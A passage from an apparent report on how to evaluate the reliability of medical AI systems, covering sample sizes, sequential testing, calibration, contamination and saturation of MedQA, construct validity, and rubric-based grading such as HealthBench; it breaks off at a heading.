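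Repeated runs on the same questions are a good way to choose between two products. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, when two models were compared across many tests, variation between runs usually mattered more than variation between questions. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the variation between questions cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. On a programming test with 164 questions, averaging over runs and comparing question by question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. This cancellation does not happen when a hospital estimates how often one product will fail on its patients, because there is no second score to subtract.

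### Case specificity

Medical educators learned to use many cases after one of their theories failed. In the 1970s, researchers expected good doctors to have a general skill at solving clinical problems. Arthur Elstein and colleagues, who reported their work in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), watched doctors and students think aloud as they dealt with actors playing patients. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, research in this period found that experts and novices both formed a few early hypotheses and tested them, but the experts' hypotheses were better. Elstein also named the weak link between performance on one case and performance on the next "case specificity".

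Many educators resisted the result. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* quotes Christine McGuire, who complained in 1985 that evaluators were still looking for a general skill despite a "mind-numbing torrent of studies" with the same findings. Later work partly supported the idea of a general skill. *Clinical competence* (Wimmers, Splinter and colleagues, 2007) compared students' final scores in ten clinical disciplines and found low to moderate correlations, which fits case specificity, but also signs of a general ability that contributed to the scores in all ten.

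Correlations between cases typically run from 0.1 to 0.3, according to *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students* (2025). If r is the average correlation, a test of n cases has a reliability of nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). With r at 0.2, ten cases give a reliability of about 0.7, and 36 cases give 0.9. These case counts are much smaller than those in the table above because it is easier to rank candidates consistently than to measure how often they fail. A consistent ranking doesn't show whether the best candidate fails once in 50 patients or once in 5,000.

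Differences between cases are not always the largest source of variation in scores. In *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* (2022), a study in Korea, they explained at most about 2% of the variance, and most of it came from the individual checklist items. Examiners there could make scores more reproducible by adding items to each case, but this would not show how the students handle an illness that the eight cases left out.

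An AI system can be just as uneven. *Multimodal reasoning agent for enhanced ophthalmic decision-making* (2025) compared AI systems and trainee doctors on eye cases, and differences between cases accounted for 28% of the variance in ratings of their diagnoses. GPT-4o, now an old model, matched the trainees' median rating of 4 on common conditions, but its median on rare ones was 1, compared with 3 for the trainees. The study had only three rare cases, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but an average over mostly common cases would have hidden it.

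### Separating the sources of error

A score also depends on who marked the work and how the task was worded. Older reliability statistics handle one such influence at a time, as *Clinical assessment of transthoracic echocardiography skills* (2015) explains, but in a real examination these influences all act together. Generalizability theory, which medical educators now use widely, estimates them jointly. The cases-and-runs formula is a simple instance of this theory.

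Generalizability theory has two stages. In a generalizability study, or G-study, the researcher varies every condition that should not affect the score, such as the examiner or the case, and estimates how much of the variance in scores each one produces. In a decision study, or D-study, the researcher puts those estimates into a formula to predict how precise a score would be with, for example, 40 cases and two examiners.

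*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) adapts this to language models that rate people's writing, with prompts, models and runs as the conditions. If a particular prompt leads a particular model to favour certain answers, the bias is the same on every run, so averaging over runs can't remove it. The tutorial also separates errors that change the ranking from errors that raise or lower everyone's score. A buyer comparing five products can ignore a set of cases that is easy for all of them, but a regulator with a fixed pass mark could end up passing all five because of it.

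How the variance divides depends heavily on the task. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) had language models recommend brands and counted the names they gave. Differences between combinations of model and question made up 84% of the variance, and differences between runs made up 16%. Yet for five of the prompts, all put to Gemini, the paper estimated that a tester would need 56 runs of each to tell them apart reliably, and there was too little data to put an upper limit on that number. Recommending brands is very different from diagnosing patients, and a hospital would have to make these estimates for its own system.

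Tests should vary the wording of each question as well as repeat it unchanged. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI tests, recommends at least three rewordings of each question, but notes that adding questions reduces variance the most. Rabanser and colleagues ran the broadest recent study of this kind, on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, five times each with the same wording and again with five paraphrases.

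Rabanser and colleagues scored a model's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate over the five runs. A task that the model always solves or always fails gets 1, and a task it solves four times out of five gets 0.36. A model that fails everything is perfectly consistent, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. Consistency was modest for every model, even though the researchers set the models' randomness to zero wherever they could. It had improved far less than accuracy over the two years, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well when the researchers deliberately made software tools fail, but rephrasing the request made many do worse. Patients phrase things in more ways than any tester will think of, so a medical test with one wording per case probably overstates reliability.

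### Stopping when the evidence is clear

All the calculations so far fix the number of cases in advance. Supervisors would rather stop as soon as they know enough, particularly if the system is doing badly. The ordinary formulas don't work if supervisors check the results after every case and stop when they look good, because a bad system then gets many chances to pass. Abraham Wald solved this problem during the Second World War and published the method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

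The tester first chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, say 2% and 5%, and decides how often to tolerate wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a system, say 5% of the time for each. After each case, the tester recalculates how many times more probable the results so far would be if the true failure rate were 5% than if it were 2%.

- The ratio starts at 1.
- Each success multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97.
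- Each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5.
- The system passes if the ratio falls to 1/19 and fails if it reaches 19. The number 19 is 0.95/0.05, and it keeps both kinds of wrong verdict to about 5%.

A system that makes no mistakes passes after 95 cases. Each mistake adds about 30 cases, since it takes that many to bring the ratio back to where it was. A system fails if it makes four mistakes within the first 27 cases.

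A simpler rule, requiring 59 clean cases, would rule out a 5% failure rate but would usually reject a good system. A system that fails 2% of the time has a 70% chance of making at least one mistake in 59 cases. Wald's test allows such a system to pass despite a mistake, after about 220 cases on average. A test with a fixed number of cases and the same error rates would need about 400. Passing still doesn't prove that the failure rate is below 2%, since the upper limit after 95 clean cases is 3.1%.

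Surgical trainers use a version of this called cumulative sum analysis, or CUSUM. They plot a line that drops a little with each success and rises a lot with each failure, and they judge the trainee by when it crosses preset boundaries. *Defining competency in flexible cystoscopy* (MacKenzie and Aning, 2016) followed one beginner in urology through 419 examinations of the bladder with a flexible camera. It set 5% as the acceptable failure rate for the whole procedure and 15% as unacceptable. The trainee first reached the standard at the 118th attempt, slipped back, and met the study's definition of competence only after 286. A professional body had recommended a minimum of 60. The study covered a single trainee, and its failure rates came from the 13 consultants who responded out of 65 asked, so 286 is no better than 60 as a universal number. CUSUM doesn't need a universal number because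 it judges each trainee on their own results.

The choice of threshold still matters. *Nurses' learning curves for ultrasound assessment of gastric content* (2026) defined competence as more than 90% correct in ten consecutive scans, which means all ten. Ten correct scans in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, and a nurse who does many scans has many chances to produce such a run.

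Computerised tests of knowledge can also stop early. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 38 models a test that matched each question to the model's estimated ability and stopped once the estimate was precise enough. It used about 37 questions, or 1.3% of a bank of 2,815 medical questions, and the results correlated at 0.988 with those from the whole bank. The test can therefore place models on a scale with few questions, but even 37 correct answers out of 37 could not show that a model's failure rate was below about 8%. The researchers present the test as a screening tool rather than a substitute for clinical validation.

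### Three assumptions

These calculations assume that the cases come from the population the system will serve, that the system stays the same, and that someone notices when it fails. In practice, all three assumptions are often false, and a larger sample doesn't fix any of them.

A tester may choose tidy cases, leave out blurred images or use only patients from a university hospital. McKinney and colleagues recommend taking consecutive cases, so that unclear ones appear as often as they do in practice. This helps, but a consecutive sample includes few cases of any rare condition. If 1 patient in 500 has a dangerous condition, 1,000 consecutive patients will include about two who have it, and a system that misses it every time will still be right on 99.8% of patients. Showing that the system misses fewer than 1% of cases takes about 300 patients with the condition. Finding them requires about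 150,000 consecutive patients or a separate test set with extra cases. Subgroups can also be too small. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety staff can apply the rule of three to age and sex groups separately. If 40 of 1,000 error-free cases were children, the upper limit on the error rate for children is about 7%, and the other 960 patients don't lower it.

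Trainees change as they learn. MacKenzie and Aning's trainee failed on 38% of the first 128 procedures, 13% of the next 128 and 6% of the rest. The overall average, 19%, doesn't describe the trainee's ability at the end. AI systems change too, and each update restarts the count of cases without a failure, apart from whatever credit the earlier record deserves. Developers can also abuse updates by trying many versions and reporting only one that passes. If each of 20 versions has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, so a tester needs to know about the versions that failed.

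A clean record means only that nobody noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) advises anyone who reads that a treatment had no serious side effects to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the detection rate is known, the upper limit on the failure rate can be corrected for it. When reviewers catch half of all failures, the limit doubles, and when they catch one in ten, 1,000 clean cases can't support a limit below 3%. Usually nobody knows the detection rate. In *Minimum standards for training in colorectal endoscopic mucosal resection* (2025), a procedure counted as a success if the supervising specialist rated it highly enough. This is common in such studies, and it makes the result depend on how well the supervisor spots failures. Testers can estimate the detection rate by adding known errors to the cases under review and counting how many the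 reviewers find.

### Counting serious errors separately

Testers often weight errors by severity, because a failure rate alone doesn't distinguish a system that misspells a drug's name in 2% of letters from one that recommends a fatal dose in 2% of letters. Rabanser and colleagues gave low, medium and high-severity violations of a task's rules weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and multiplied the average severity by how often violations occurred. Errors can also be weighted by type. McKinney and colleagues describe a score for lists of diagnoses that can penalise a missed diagnosis more heavily than an unnecessary one.

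Weights are useful for comparing systems, but they are value judgments. On the scale above, four trivial violations are as bad as one severe one, and few patients would agree if the severe one were a fatal dose. Testers should at least set the weights before seeing any results. Averages can also hide a rare disaster, which is why Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score and treated it as a separate requirement.

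For medicine, it is clearer to set a separate limit for each grade of error. A hospital might accept minor errors in up to 5% of cases but life-threatening ones in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Showing that a system meets the first limit takes 59 cases without a minor error, while the second takes about 3,000 without a life-threatening one, so the limit on the most serious errors determines how many cases the test needs. The limits should also be stricter for a system that acts alone. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a system that is right 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may still be useful to someone who checks its work.

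### Calibration and deferral

A system with a modest failure rate could still be safe if it identified the cases it was likely to get wrong and passed them to a clinician, which is called deferral. Deferral works only if the system's stated confidence is lower on those cases, so testers check whether it is.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. Testers usually check this by sorting answers into bands by confidence and comparing the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A system can have one without the other. For example, a system that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless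 for deciding which cases to defer. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, combines calibration and discrimination, so a tester should also report each separately.

Suppose a system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and a hospital has it defer the 100 cases it is least sure about to doctors. If 40 of the mistakes are among those 100, the system gets 10 of the remaining 900 wrong, an error rate of 1.1%. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, only about five of the mistakes will be among the deferred cases. The error rate on the rest will still be about 5%, even though the doctors have 100 extra cases to review.

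McKinney and colleagues report that studies have found language models overconfident. In non-medical tests by Rabanser and colleagues, calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. A hospital can correct poor calibration from its own records, for instance by treating a stated 95% as 85%, but it can't correct poor discrimination this way, because no such adjustment will separate right answers from wrong ones that carry the same confidence.

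Mistakes in the reference standard distort these measures too. Earlier reviewers had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks in one part of τ-bench. When Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, the models' calibration scores rose, because the errors had made confident, correct work count as overconfidence. A medical test would be unfair in the same way if the panel's agreed diagnosis were sometimes wrong.

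A test of deferral must also include cases the system should defer. If every case has enough information for an answer, the test can't show what the system does when a child's weight is missing from a request for a drug dose. The tester should report the share of cases deferred along with the error rate on the rest, because a system can avoid every error by deferring every case. The zero-failure limit applies only to the cases the system answered: if it defers 700 of 1,000 and gets the other 300 right, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1%, not 0.3%.

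## Examination questions and other benchmarks with set answers

Showing that an AI system is reliable can take thousands of observed cases, and tests with set answers are the cheapest way to get them because a computer can mark the answers without an expert. These tests are also the most common evidence about medical AI. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from a five-year period and finds that researchers tested models on public benchmarks made from medical examinations in 60% of them.

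### How MedQA works

Those papers used MedQA more often than any other benchmark. Di Jin and colleagues published it in 2021, using questions from licensing examinations in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, and most testers use a fixed set of 1,273 of them. Each question begins with a vignette, such as a paragraph about a 60-year-old smoker who has lost weight and has a high blood calcium level. It then asks for the diagnosis or the next step and lists four or five options. The score is the percentage of questions for which the model picks the letter in the answer key, so a wrong answer that would kill the patient lowers the score no more than a harmless one.

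*AgentClinic* (2024) reports that the best score rose from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023. Human candidates need 60% to pass, and the paper gives 87% for human experts. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) reports 96% for OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from late 2024, and scores have hardly risen since.

As of April 2026, o1 led the company Vals AI's public *MedQA* ranking with 96.52%, followed by GPT 5.1 with 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 96.37%. The gap between first and third place is about two of the test's 1,273 questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Vishwanath and colleagues found a slightly higher top score in a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports their results on US licensing questions as 97.4% for Gemini, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and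 88.4% for UpToDate, which are both products made for clinicians.

### Contamination

A model may get a question right because the question and its answer were in its training data, which is called contamination. MedQA has been online for five years, so this could easily have happened. But it would take a lot of contamination to explain the top scores. A model that could answer 85% of the questions without having seen any of them would need to have memorised about 73% of the test to reach 96%.

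Testers can check directly whether a model has memorised examination questions. In a 2023 study of GPT-4, Harsha Nori and colleagues gave the model the first half of questions and checked whether it could reproduce the second half. They found no sign that it could. This method can prove that a model has seen a question before, but it can't rule that out, because a model may remember which answer goes with a question without being able to recite the question.

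Keeping the questions secret is safer. Zheng and colleagues used a question bank from a Chinese national test for medical undergraduates, and none of its questions are public. But testing a commercial model over the internet still means sending questions to a company's computers. Because the test Zheng and colleagues used adapts to each model, it needs only a few dozen questions, so a secret bank should last longer.

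### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Models can sometimes answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models saw the options but not the question. They beat the baseline in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 33 percentage points.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Suhana Bedi and colleagues looked for this problem in MedQA. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", reasoning that a model that had worked out the answer would notice it was missing. They kept the 68 altered questions that a clinician confirmed still made sense. All six models did worse on these, with drops ranging from about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 to 38 for Llama 3.3.

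Lasik and colleagues tried this on a much larger scale. They took an existing collection of Polish medical examinations, added over 15,000 questions, and changed the questions in four ways:

- **Multiple statements:** The original options were combinations of numbered statements, such as "1 and 3". In the new version, the model has to list all the true statements itself.
- **Multiple answers:** The researchers removed options such as "C and D are correct", so the model has to pick every correct answer.
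- **Substitution:** "None of the answers is correct" replaced the correct option.
- **Open answers:** The researchers removed the options, and another AI model marked the replies.

At least one of these changes was possible for 68% of the roughly 38,000 questions. The best of the 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28.4 points on the English questions and 31 on the Polish ones. The researchers found little evidence of contamination, so memorised answers probably don't explain the drop.

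Missing knowledge probably explains only part of the drop. If a model judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. In the original format, being sure of one or two statements is often enough to rule out the wrong combinations. Open questions can have good answers that the examiners didn't think of, which Lasik and colleagues found was one reason the AI grader and medical experts disagreed. The substituted option is also a problem, because examination candidates learn to pick the best answer on the list even if it isn't ideal. Doctors might lose marks on the altered questions too, and without their scores nobody can tell how much of the drop is specific to AI. Still, nobody treating a patient is given five options to choose from, so the lower scores are probably the better guide to what a model can do unaided.

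The instructions can also distort scores. An earlier version of the Polish benchmark included a sample answer to show the format, and models tended to pick the letter in the sample.

A different approach is to keep altering a question until the model fails. *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), a summary by the German research institute MCML of work by Jiazhen Pan and colleagues, describes an automated tester that does this. For example, it might have a patient with a skin rash mention that their father recently had a heart attack. Models with good examination scores often failed when the tester added such distractions. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but a tester that searches for longer will find more failures, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often a model would fail with ordinary patients.

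### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can't tell them apart. Item response theory, which Zheng and colleagues' adaptive test relies on, explains why such a test provides so little information. It gives the chance of a correct answer as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the examinee's ability, β is the question's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the question separates stronger examinees from weaker ones. The information one answer gives about ability is α²P(1 − P), which is highest when the examinee has a 50% chance of being right. The adaptive test therefore selects questions that the model has about a 50% chance of getting right.

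In this bank α averages about 1, so a well-matched question gives about 0.25 units of information, and the test takes about 40 such questions to reach the precision at which it stops. If the model has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, each answer gives only about 0.05 units, and the same precision takes more than 200 questions. The bank's difficulty ratings come from more than 40,000 medical students, and its hardest question suits someone about 1.4 standard deviations above the average student. The bank can rank models of mixed ability, but it would be much less efficient at separating models that outperform nearly all students.

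Mistakes in the answer key also matter more as scores rise. When clinicians rechecked MedQA for Google's Med-Gemini project in 2024, they judged 7.4% of the questions unfit for use, for reasons such as missing information or a wrong answer in the key. A model that scores 96.5% must agree with the key on more than half of these questions. It could guess some of the answers from context, but good reasoning seldom leads to an incorrect answer in the key, so a score this high is weak evidence of contamination or examination technique.

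Saturation is partly good news, because it means the best models can answer nearly all questions like those medical students must answer to qualify. But a hospital choosing among these models will learn almost nothing more from their MedQA scores.

### Whether MedQA measures medical ability

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that high scores can be irrelevant or misleading when a test is only weakly linked to that ability. Psychologists have faced this problem since at least the 1950s, because nobody can observe intelligence or depression directly. Alaa and colleagues use psychologists' methods to ask whether MedQA's questions cover the work that doctors do, and whether a model's answers predict how it handles real cases.

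MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment compared with notes from a large academic hospital. Its vignettes also mention far fewer medical concepts than real notes do, because the question writers left out whatever the answer didn't require.

To test prediction, the researchers matched each question to notes on ten patients in which a doctor had entered the correct answer, such as a particular drug or diagnosis, under "Assessment and Plan". They tested seven models on both the questions and the notes. The last column of this table is not in the paper but is calculated from the other three.

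| Model | MedQA | Hospital notes | Notes, if MedQA answer was right | Notes, if MedQA answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | about 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | about 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | about 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |

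Alaa and colleagues conclude that MedQA answers don't strongly predict performance on real cases, because accuracy after a right answer is little better than overall accuracy. But overall accuracy already includes the cases where the MedQA answer was right. It is fairer to compare the last two columns, which differ by at least 17 points for five of the seven models. The results therefore support MedQA more than Alaa and colleagues suggest, except for GPT-4, whose MedQA answers predicted almost nothing.

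All seven models still did much worse on the notes than a perfect test would imply, and their ranking changed. The correlation between the two rankings is about zero, although seven models are too few to establish much. A lack of skill is only one possible reason for the lower scores. The notes came without answer options, and GPT-4 often gave no answer, possibly out of caution rather than ignorance. The researchers also accept that a patient and a question may not be similar just because they share a correct answer.

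Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to measure validity across many general, non-medical benchmarks. Psychologists often explain people's scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities. When researchers did the same for language models, the main "ability" they found was mostly a stand-in for model size, since larger models do better at almost everything. Kearns used a statistical model in which size raises abilities, and abilities raise scores with some error. This approach predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method that ignored measurement error. A medical version could help show whether a high MedQA score reflects medical knowledge or just general ability.

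### Benchmarks closer to practice

Hospital records are full of abbreviations and odd phrasing that examination questions avoid. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 87 tasks in nine languages, built from health records, case reports and online consultations. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.2 out of 100 on these tasks, though it had scored 92 on US licensing questions. The journal version tested 95 models, and Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* gives the top score as 44.8%.

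The 92 is a percentage of correct answers, while the BRIDGE score averages different measures for different kinds of task, so the two scores don't show that models are half as good at real work as at examinations. In the first version, the best score was 87.6 for judging whether one statement follows from another, but 9.9 for assigning standard medical codes. Few doctors could assign those codes from memory either. Wu and colleagues had no human scores for comparison and didn't recheck the reference answers.

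Some of the gap arose because the prompts didn't make clear what the task required. When the researchers added five worked examples to each prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 43.8 to 55.5. Five examples can't teach a model much medicine, but they can show it which details to extract and how to present them. A hospital can supply such examples too, so the higher score is closer to what it could expect. It should also look at the score for its intended task. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) recommends breaking scores down rather than averaging across unlike tasks.

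Script concordance tests measure how well someone updates a judgment. The examinee reads a short case with a possible diagnosis, learns a new fact, and rates from −2 to +2 how much it changes the likelihood of that diagnosis. If a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung and learns that the patient wears contact lenses, the right rating is 0. A panel of experts answers the same questions, and examinees get full credit for the panel's most common rating and partial credit for less common ones.

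Liam McCoy and colleagues gave 750 of these questions to ten models in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (2025). The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67.8%. The models often matched or beat medical students, but they did worse than senior residents and experienced doctors. They chose the extreme ratings too often and 0 too rarely, which means irrelevant facts misled them.

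This result is easier to interpret than the BRIDGE gap because doctors took the same test under the same scoring rules. Difficulty alone can't explain it, though the scoring method may explain some of it. Matthew Lineberry and colleagues warned in 2013 that someone who always picks the middle of the scale can outscore many genuine examinees. A model that correctly sees that a fact supports the diagnosis can lose marks for choosing +2 instead of +1. But giving weight to irrelevant facts is a real fault in a system that advises patients, because patients mention many of them.

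A systematic review of 39 medical benchmarks compared tests of knowledge with tests of practice and concluded that examination scores are misleading proxies for clinical readiness. The tests in such a comparison come from different teams and differ in format and scoring rules. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this problem in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* by writing all their tests themselves and giving them to the same ten recent systems.

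| Test | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about guidelines | 97.5–99.7% |
| Written cases that state the clinical question | 29.2–65.8% |
| Real laboratory reports, with the problem left unstated | 18.2–44.7% |

Zhao and colleagues warn that the formats and scoring still differ, so the drop isn't due to difficulty alone. Physicians had listed what a good answer to each open question should contain, and longer answers tended to score higher. One group of points required the model to state the relevant rule and name a source for it. The models earned 16.5% of these points on the laboratory reports, but a doctor who gave correct advice without naming a guideline would lose them too. Scores on other open-answer benchmarks, such as HealthBench and NOHARM, also depend on the scoring criteria.

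The models also earned only 16% of the points for recommendations on these reports, compared with 77% for picking out the relevant information. Missing citations explain this gap less easily. It suggests that even recent models have often learned the guideline but don't apply it to a patient's results to give the expected advice. They rarely made the safety-critical errors on the physicians' list, so many of the lost points were for omissions rather than dangerous advice.

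### What a correlation of 0.59 allows

The best evidence in favour of examination benchmarks comes from Kim and Yoon. They collected 702 clinical evaluations of 85 language models from 168 studies and compared the results with the models' benchmark scores. MedQA was the most predictive benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.59. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

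Another measure, Kendall's tau, is easier to interpret. If there are no ties, adding 1 to tau and halving the result gives the share of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order. Tau for MedQA was 0.52, so the model with the higher MedQA score also did better in the clinical evaluation in about 76% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. MedQA predicted performance better on some tasks than on others.

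| Clinical task | Rank correlation with MedQA | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 | 87% |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 81% |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 72% |
| Overall management | 0.48 | 73% |
| Extracting information from text | 0.28 | 60% |

The treatment figure comes from only five sets of evaluations. For extracting information, the kind of task where BRIDGE found low scores, MedQA is not much better than a coin toss.

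Many of these "clinical" evaluations were themselves examinations. In 66% of them, models answered multiple-choice questions, and few involved actual patients. This probably raised the correlation, but not by much, because it was still 0.55 in evaluations where people rated the models' answers. Kim and Yoon also estimated 42% of the medical benchmark scores because no published figures existed. However, the average evaluation compared fewer than four models, and some used as few as 20 cases. Small samples add noise, which usually lowers a correlation, so the true correlation could be higher than 0.59.

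The correlation may have little to do with medicine, though. A test of school mathematics problems predicted clinical performance almost as well, with a correlation of 0.54, and a programming test reached 0.52. The likely explanation, which Kearns's work points to, is that larger and more capable models tend to do better at everything. A buyer may still find the prediction useful, but these results undermine the claim that MedQA measures clinical skill specifically.

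A hospital can't tell from a ranking whether the top model is safe. The correlation also comes from models ranging from very weak to very strong, whereas a hospital will choose among strong models with similar scores. If the scores on its shortlist are spread only a fifth as widely as those in the study, a correlation of 0.6 shrinks to about 0.15, assuming a roughly linear relationship. MedQA can't help a hospital choose between models whose scores differ by a tenth of a point.

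### Choosing candidates

*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a 2026 paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, argues that benchmarks should be used only to find promising systems, not to justify using those systems on patients. It points out that many health AI systems with high accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores have benefited patients. It calls for more prospective studies, which follow a system's performance on new cases.

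*More than Marketing?* (2024) interviewed people who work with AI and found that they used benchmarks mainly to compare models. One interviewee had never seen anyone base a decision to launch a product on a benchmark, and another got nervous when people did.

The best defence of these benchmarks is that often no other evidence is available. Wu and colleagues argue that clinical trials are necessary for the riskiest uses but are slow and expensive, and can't cover every use of every new model. Alaa and colleagues add that most researchers can't install a model in a hospital to see whether it helps, and that simulated consultations are also constructed tests and raise the same questions about validity.

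This is a good argument for better benchmarks, but an examination score isn't evidence that a system will help patients, even when trials are scarce. However, the position paper's rule is too strict for some office tasks. If a hospital wants a system to assign billing codes, testing it on a large set of the hospital's own recent records with carefully checked codes is very close to the job itself. A good result could justify starting to use the system, with staff checking its output. No comparable set of answers exists for a conversation with a worried patient.

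Even choosing candidates by examination score can exclude a system that does well on real clinical material. OpenEvidence scored almost eight points below Gemini on the licensing questions in Vishwanath and colleagues' study, so a hospital that kept only the top scorers on MedQA would have dropped it. One of the study's reviewers, in the published *Peer Review File*, accepted that general models may well score highly on benchmarks but thought the study's design too flawed to support its conclusions. In Zhao and colleagues' test, OpenEvidence came first of ten on the real laboratory reports, although the researchers had to use its website and so couldn't test it under the same conditions as the others. A low pass mark is safer, since it removes systems that lack basic knowledge and leaves the rest for tests closer to the work.

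## Open answers and simulated consultations graded by experts

Having the system write its own answer or hold a whole conversation is a more realistic test than multiple choice, but it is harder to grade. Two doctors may disagree about the same answer, and grading thousands of answers would take more of doctors' time than most researchers can pay for.

### Turning an answer into a score

Evaluators usually mark open answers with a rubric, a written list of criteria. Some rubrics describe levels of quality. For example, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) scores factual accuracy from 1 to 5. An answer gets 1 if it contains a false statement that could directly harm the patient, such as a wrong dose, and 3 if its mistakes are minor and wouldn't mislead anyone. The grader still has to decide what counts as minor. Other rubrics list the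 small points a good answer should make, and the grader marks each one as present or absent. These rubrics leave less to the grader's judgment, but someone has to write a new one for every case.

HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known benchmark of this second type. It has 5,000 conversations about health, many written by a language model, and a group of 262 physicians wrote the criteria for a good reply to each. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions, according to Jiang and colleagues' review, *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful content.

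Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish two-year-old. A rubric in HealthBench's style might look like this, with the last column showing the marks for one imaginary reply.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to dose by the child's weight | 9 | Yes |
| Lists signs that need urgent care | 8 | No |
| States the minimum gap between doses | 6 | Yes |
| Says the aim is comfort, not a normal temperature | 2 | No |
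| Uses jargon the parent is unlikely to know | −3 | Yes |
| Suggests giving aspirin as well | −10 | No |

The reply earns 9 + 6 − 3 = 12 points. The maximum is 25, so it scores 48%. The benchmark's overall score is the average across all conversations.

Adding up points lets good advice offset dangerous advice. A reply that made all four useful points but also suggested aspirin, which can cause a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children, would get 15 out of 25 (60%), more than the incomplete but safer reply. Jiang and colleagues recommend capping the score of any answer with a safety-critical error so that it can't score well.

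They also describe a study by Ismail and colleagues in which models met 80–90% of the low-stakes criteria but only 32–42% of the safety-critical ones. The study used just five scenarios, which clinicians had made difficult on purpose, so those percentages are weak evidence of how models handle ordinary questions. But a tester who counted every criterion equally would have missed the low scores on the safety-critical ones.

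### Checking the grader

OpenAI used its own model GPT-4.1 to mark HealthBench. The grader gets the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and marks whether the reply meets it. Physicians made the same judgement for 34 criteria that recur in many conversations. The grader scored 0.71 against the physicians on macro F1, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.5. That is not very high, but the grader scored higher than the average physician in five of seven themes when the researchers compared individual physicians with their colleagues in the same way. Physicians often disagreed about whether a reply had met a criterion, even though several of them had agreed that the criterion mattered.

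When OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, its best model, o3, scored 60%, and GPT-4o, from a year earlier, scored 32%. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, o3 scored 32% and GPT-5, released that August, scored 46%. These scores are the percentage of available points earned, not the percentage of replies that were good.

Jiang and colleagues point out that correlation with experts is a weaker check on a grader than agreement with them. A grader that gave every answer 20 points too many would correlate perfectly with the experts and still pass systems that they would fail.

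### NOHARM

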